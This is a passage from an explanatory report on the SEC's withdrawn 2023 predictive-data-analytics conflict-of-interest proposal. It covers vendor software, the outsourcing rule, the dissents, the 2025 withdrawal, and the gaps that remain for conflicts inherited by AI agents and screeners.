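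Firms could also neutralise a conflict by having trained staff check the software's output before passing it on. The SEC expected that this wouldn't be possible where software dealt with investors directly, which is how most AI agents work.

### Going beyond disclosure

Under the older duties, a firm can often address a conflict by disclosing it, as long as its advice still serves the customer's best interest. Disclosure alone would never have been enough under the proposal if the conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's.

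The SEC penalised Ally partly for not disclosing why its robo-adviser held so much of clients' money in cash. Under the proposed rule, Ally would probably also have had to determine whether the cash allocation put its own interest ahead of theirs and, if so, change it.

The SEC argued that disclosure works badly for software that adapts to each customer. A single notice at the start would have to cover every conflict that might arise, so it would be too long or too vague to use. Notices with every interaction would be too numerous to read. And where an app relies on habit or impulse, giving the customer more information wouldn't solve the problem.

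The earlier experiments with human advisers and chatbots mostly support the SEC on this point. An AI agent that reads a disclosure for its user may make better use of it, particularly if the disclosure gives the size of each payment. The proposal didn't require firms to make that kind of disclosure.

The proposal would have changed the rules less than it first appears. In December, the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023) reported that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had said existing rules already prevented firms from addressing these conflicts through disclosure alone. For recommendations, the proposal would mainly have added compulsory testing and a duty to correct the software itself. The bigger change was to cover brokers' dealings with customers that involve no recommendation, which Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover. Robinhood, whose customers choose their own trades, had pointed out in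 2021 that the regulation didn't apply to that business model.

### Software from a vendor

The proposal's definition of covered technology included products that firms licensed from other companies. The SEC said that a firm without access to the source code could comply by studying the vendor's documentation, if it was detailed enough, and relying more heavily on tests to find functions that the documentation didn't mention. A firm that couldn't identify all the conflicts associated with a "black box" would probably have had to modify it, restrict its use or give it up. SEC examiners had found in 2021 that advisers using white-label platforms generally couldn't change the code, which would have ruled out modification for many of them.

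The SEC also asked whether a material change in the data should trigger a new test even if the algorithm stayed the same. Such a requirement would matter for a service whose ranking depends on which companies are currently paying it.

But all of this testing was meant to find the firm's own interest. In the earlier example, an adviser pays full price for a fund screener while fund companies pay the screener for higher positions. The screener is covered technology, and the adviser's recommendation is an investor interaction. But neither the adviser nor its staff gains anything from the ranking, so there is no conflict under the proposed definition. An A/B test of whether the screener favored the adviser's revenue would find nothing, because the ranking doesn't take that revenue into account. The client could still end up in the more expensive fund even though the adviser had complied with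 the rule.

The result might be the same if the adviser got the screener free because fund companies paid for it. The adviser would gain from using the screener, but not from any particular ranking. The SEC stated that a firm wouldn't trigger the rule merely by considering a technology's cost when deciding whether to use it. The fiduciary duty is broader, because it covers any interest that might bias an adviser. The proposal would clearly have applied if the screener had passed some of the fund companies' money to the adviser and factored those payments into its ranking.

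The proposed definition of a conflict of interest covered the interests of the firm and of individuals associated with it, but did not clearly cover those of affiliated companies. The SEC asked whether it should include affiliates' interests, and noted that many of its cases over undisclosed conflicts, such as the one against Schwab, had involved affiliates.

The SEC recognised that software can inherit a conflict. It warned that advice from a chatbot trained on a firm's past conversations with investors "may inherit" the conflicts in those conversations. It also asked whether data produced by another covered technology, which might have conflicts of its own, should meet a separate standard. The results that a paid screener returns to an AI agent fit that description well.

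In another question, the SEC asked whether the rule should also apply when a firm considers "any factor which is not directly in the interest of the investor". This test would have closed the gap by covering a commission paid to a vendor, since it doesn't depend on who receives the money. It would also have covered many harmless factors, and critics already thought the proposal too broad.

The proposed rule would have applied only to brokers and to investment advisers that were registered with the SEC or required to be. The maker of a general AI assistant would have had no obligations under it unless the law already required that company to register.

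### The outsourcing proposal

On 26 October 2022, nine months before the analytics proposal, the SEC proposed a separate rule on outsourcing by investment advisers. It would have prohibited registered advisers from outsourcing certain services or functions unless they first met minimum requirements. In some cases, an adviser would have needed reasonable assurances that the outside company could meet standards set by the Investment Advisers Act and its rules. In 2023, the SEC referred to this proposal when it discussed technology that a firm licenses and can't fully inspect.

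The outsourcing rule came closer to addressing inherited conflicts, because its requirements didn't depend on whether the adviser gained anything. An adviser that has to vet a fund screener before hiring it could also ask who else pays the screener. But an assurance that a vendor meets legal standards doesn't identify the vendor's sponsors or correct a biased ranking.

The rule would also have suited some AI agents poorly. An adviser could vet a screener that it planned to use for years, but it could hardly vet the tools of an agent that picks them from a directory while answering a question, unless it limited the agent to services it had already approved. It is also unclear whether a single call to a screener would have counted as outsourcing a function. The rule didn't apply to brokers or to the makers of general assistants, and it covered only certain functions.

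If the SEC had adopted both proposals, an adviser would have had to vet some vendors and test their software for the adviser's own conflicts of interest. The analytics rule would not have required the adviser to neutralise a conflict that was entirely the vendor's. Clients would have depended on the adviser's duty of care to protect them from such a conflict, as they do now.

### The SEC's economic case

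The SEC described this as a principal-agent problem. An investor hires a firm that knows more about the products and has different incentives, and complicated software makes it harder for the investor to notice when those incentives matter. A conflict in software can also affect many customers at once. The SEC cited research showing that frequent traders earn lower returns after costs, and studies that compared some trading apps to gambling products.

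It also argued that firms don't bear the full cost of the harm. If many customers follow similar prompts, they may buy or sell at the same time, which can make prices more volatile for everyone. This is an argument for regulation even when each customer understands the conflict.

The rule would have affected an industry that, in early 2023, included 15,402 registered investment advisers and 3,504 registered brokers. About three-quarters of the brokers reported business with retail customers, and the advisers had about 44 million clients who were neither wealthy individuals nor institutions. The SEC described the rule's benefits but did not estimate them in dollars, so nobody could compare them directly with the costs.

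According to Commissioner Hester Peirce's dissent, the SEC estimated that a firm with simple software would need 25 hours of work at first and 12.5 hours a year after that, while a firm with complex software would need 350 hours and then 175 a year. 175 hours is a little more than four weeks of one person's time. That would be trivial for a large brokerage, but the estimate looks low for a firm that has to identify every conflict in a large language model.

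### The dissents

The commissioners approved the proposal by three to two. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objected most strongly to its treatment of disclosure. Peirce argued that US securities law assumes informed investors can think for themselves, but the SEC was treating them as helpless against software designed to exploit their psychology. Peirce asked whether the SEC would next make decisions for investors it considered incapable.

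Peirce also argued that the rule was hostile to technology despite the SEC's claim of neutrality, because only firms that used certain tools would face its tests. The SEC accepted that the cost of complying might lead some firms to give up automated advice. Small firms would be the most likely to do so, leaving their clients with worse or more expensive service. Peirce asked how any firm could be confident that it had tested enough to find one self-serving factor among thousands.

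Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, focused on the definitions and called the proposal "breathtakingly broad". Uyeda wrote that it could cover a desktop calculator or even an abacus, and that firms would spend countless hours documenting why such things posed no conflict. Uyeda also thought the rule unnecessary, because the SEC had adopted Regulation Best Interest and explained advisers' fiduciary duty only four years earlier. If the gap was brokers' dealings that involve no recommendation, Uyeda argued, the SEC should have written a rule for those alone.

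The complaint that the definition was too broad is sound, although the abacus example exaggerates it, since a tool had to predict or guide investment behaviour to count. A retirement calculator that projects future savings would have counted, and so would many ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC tried to reduce the burden by letting firms take simpler steps for simple tools and list straightforward spreadsheets as a single entry in their records. A narrower definition would have reduced the burden just as well, with less uncertainty.

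The argument that existing duties were enough is harder to judge. The SEC used them successfully against Schwab, Wahed and Ally, which supports the dissenters. But those cases came after the harm, in Schwab's case years after it began. The examiners also found that many robo-advisers didn't test whether their advice suited clients, which suggests that a general duty doesn't reliably lead firms to check their software. An explicit testing requirement could have applied to automated advice without covering every spreadsheet.

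Neither dissent mentioned the gap for vendors' conflicts. Both commissioners wanted a narrower rule, and closing that gap would have broadened it.

### What others said

The fund industry's trade association, ICI, also called the proposal broad and noted that it would set essentially identical standards for brokers and advisers. Other opponents told the SEC that compliance costs would drive out small competitors and that the rule treated investors as if they could not safely hear a sales message. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents companies that sell annuities and similar products, complained of broad and prescriptive burdens, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

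Supporters, including several legal academics, answered that software now shapes what investors do long before anyone makes a formal recommendation. They thought the rule would make firms aware of conflicts they might otherwise never look for. A legal clinic at Pace University had told the SEC in 2021 that many of its survey respondents believed app features such as lists of top-moving shares and push notifications had influenced their decisions.

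This evidence concerns prompts that people see on a screen, so it supports a rule on trading apps better than it supports the definition the SEC chose. The SEC offered much less evidence that spreadsheets or back-office models were harming anyone.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted on a recommendation about the proposal in March 2024, according to a comment letter from the SEC Investor Advocate. The SEC never issued a final version.

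### The withdrawal and what followed

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew 14 proposals made under its previous leadership. They included the analytics rule and the outsourcing rule (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda*, 2025). The withdrawal took effect on 17 June.

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency doesn't intend to issue final rules on any of the 14 withdrawn proposals, and that it would publish a new proposal if it later decided to regulate any of these areas. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) says that the public could then comment again, and that few observers had expected the current commissioners to adopt the old proposals. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler Era Rulemaking Agenda* connects the decision to the regulatory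 freeze that the Trump administration ordered on 20 January 2025. The withdrawal therefore reflects a change of administration more than an assessment of whether the rule would have worked.

Since the withdrawal, the SEC has continued to police automated advice under the older duties, through examinations and the Ally case. The most relevant result for inherited conflicts is its examiners' 2026 finding about financial incentives in how advisers choose service providers. That finding covers situations like the free screener, which the withdrawn rule might have missed.

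FINRA said in a 2021 notice that a broker that hands a task to a vendor still has a duty to supervise it. The notice covers outsourcing in general, so a broker has to work out for itself what supervision means when the vendor is an AI service that ranks products.

### What existing duties still cover

The table compares the current position with what the analytics proposal would have added.

| Conduct | Current duties | Under the 2023 proposal |
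|---|---|---|
| An adviser's software favours funds that pay the adviser | Eliminate the conflict or obtain informed consent; the advice must still serve the client | Test the software and remove or neutralise the bias |
| A broker's app prompts customers to trade more, without a recommendation | Antifraud law and FINRA's general conduct rules | Test the app and remove or neutralise any prompt that puts the broker first |
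| An adviser or broker recommends a fund from a screener that fund companies pay, and gains nothing itself | The adviser's duty of care or the broker's care obligation | Nothing further, because the firm has no conflict |
| A general assistant from an unregistered company recommends the same fund | Mainly consumer law, unless the company counts as an adviser | Nothing further |
| An agent recommends a loan from a paid comparison site | Consumer-finance law | Nothing, because a loan isn't an investment |

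The second row shows the clearest loss from the withdrawal. A broker that uses AI to decide when to prompt each customer doesn't have to meet the best-interest standard unless a prompt amounts to a recommendation, and it has no specific duty to test whether the prompts serve the customer or the broker. An adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship, so the withdrawal made less difference to advisers' clients.

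Regulation Best Interest and the rule proposed in 2023 both leave some conflicts unaddressed. A trading app could show a vendor's list of "top funds", ranked partly by what fund companies pay the vendor, without recommending any of them. Regulation Best Interest wouldn't apply, because it covers only recommendations. Under the 2023 proposal, showing the list would have counted as an investor interaction, but not as a conflict if the broker earned nothing from the ranking. The broker would risk breaking antifraud law if it called the list impartial while knowing about the payments, but it has no clear duty to find out about them.
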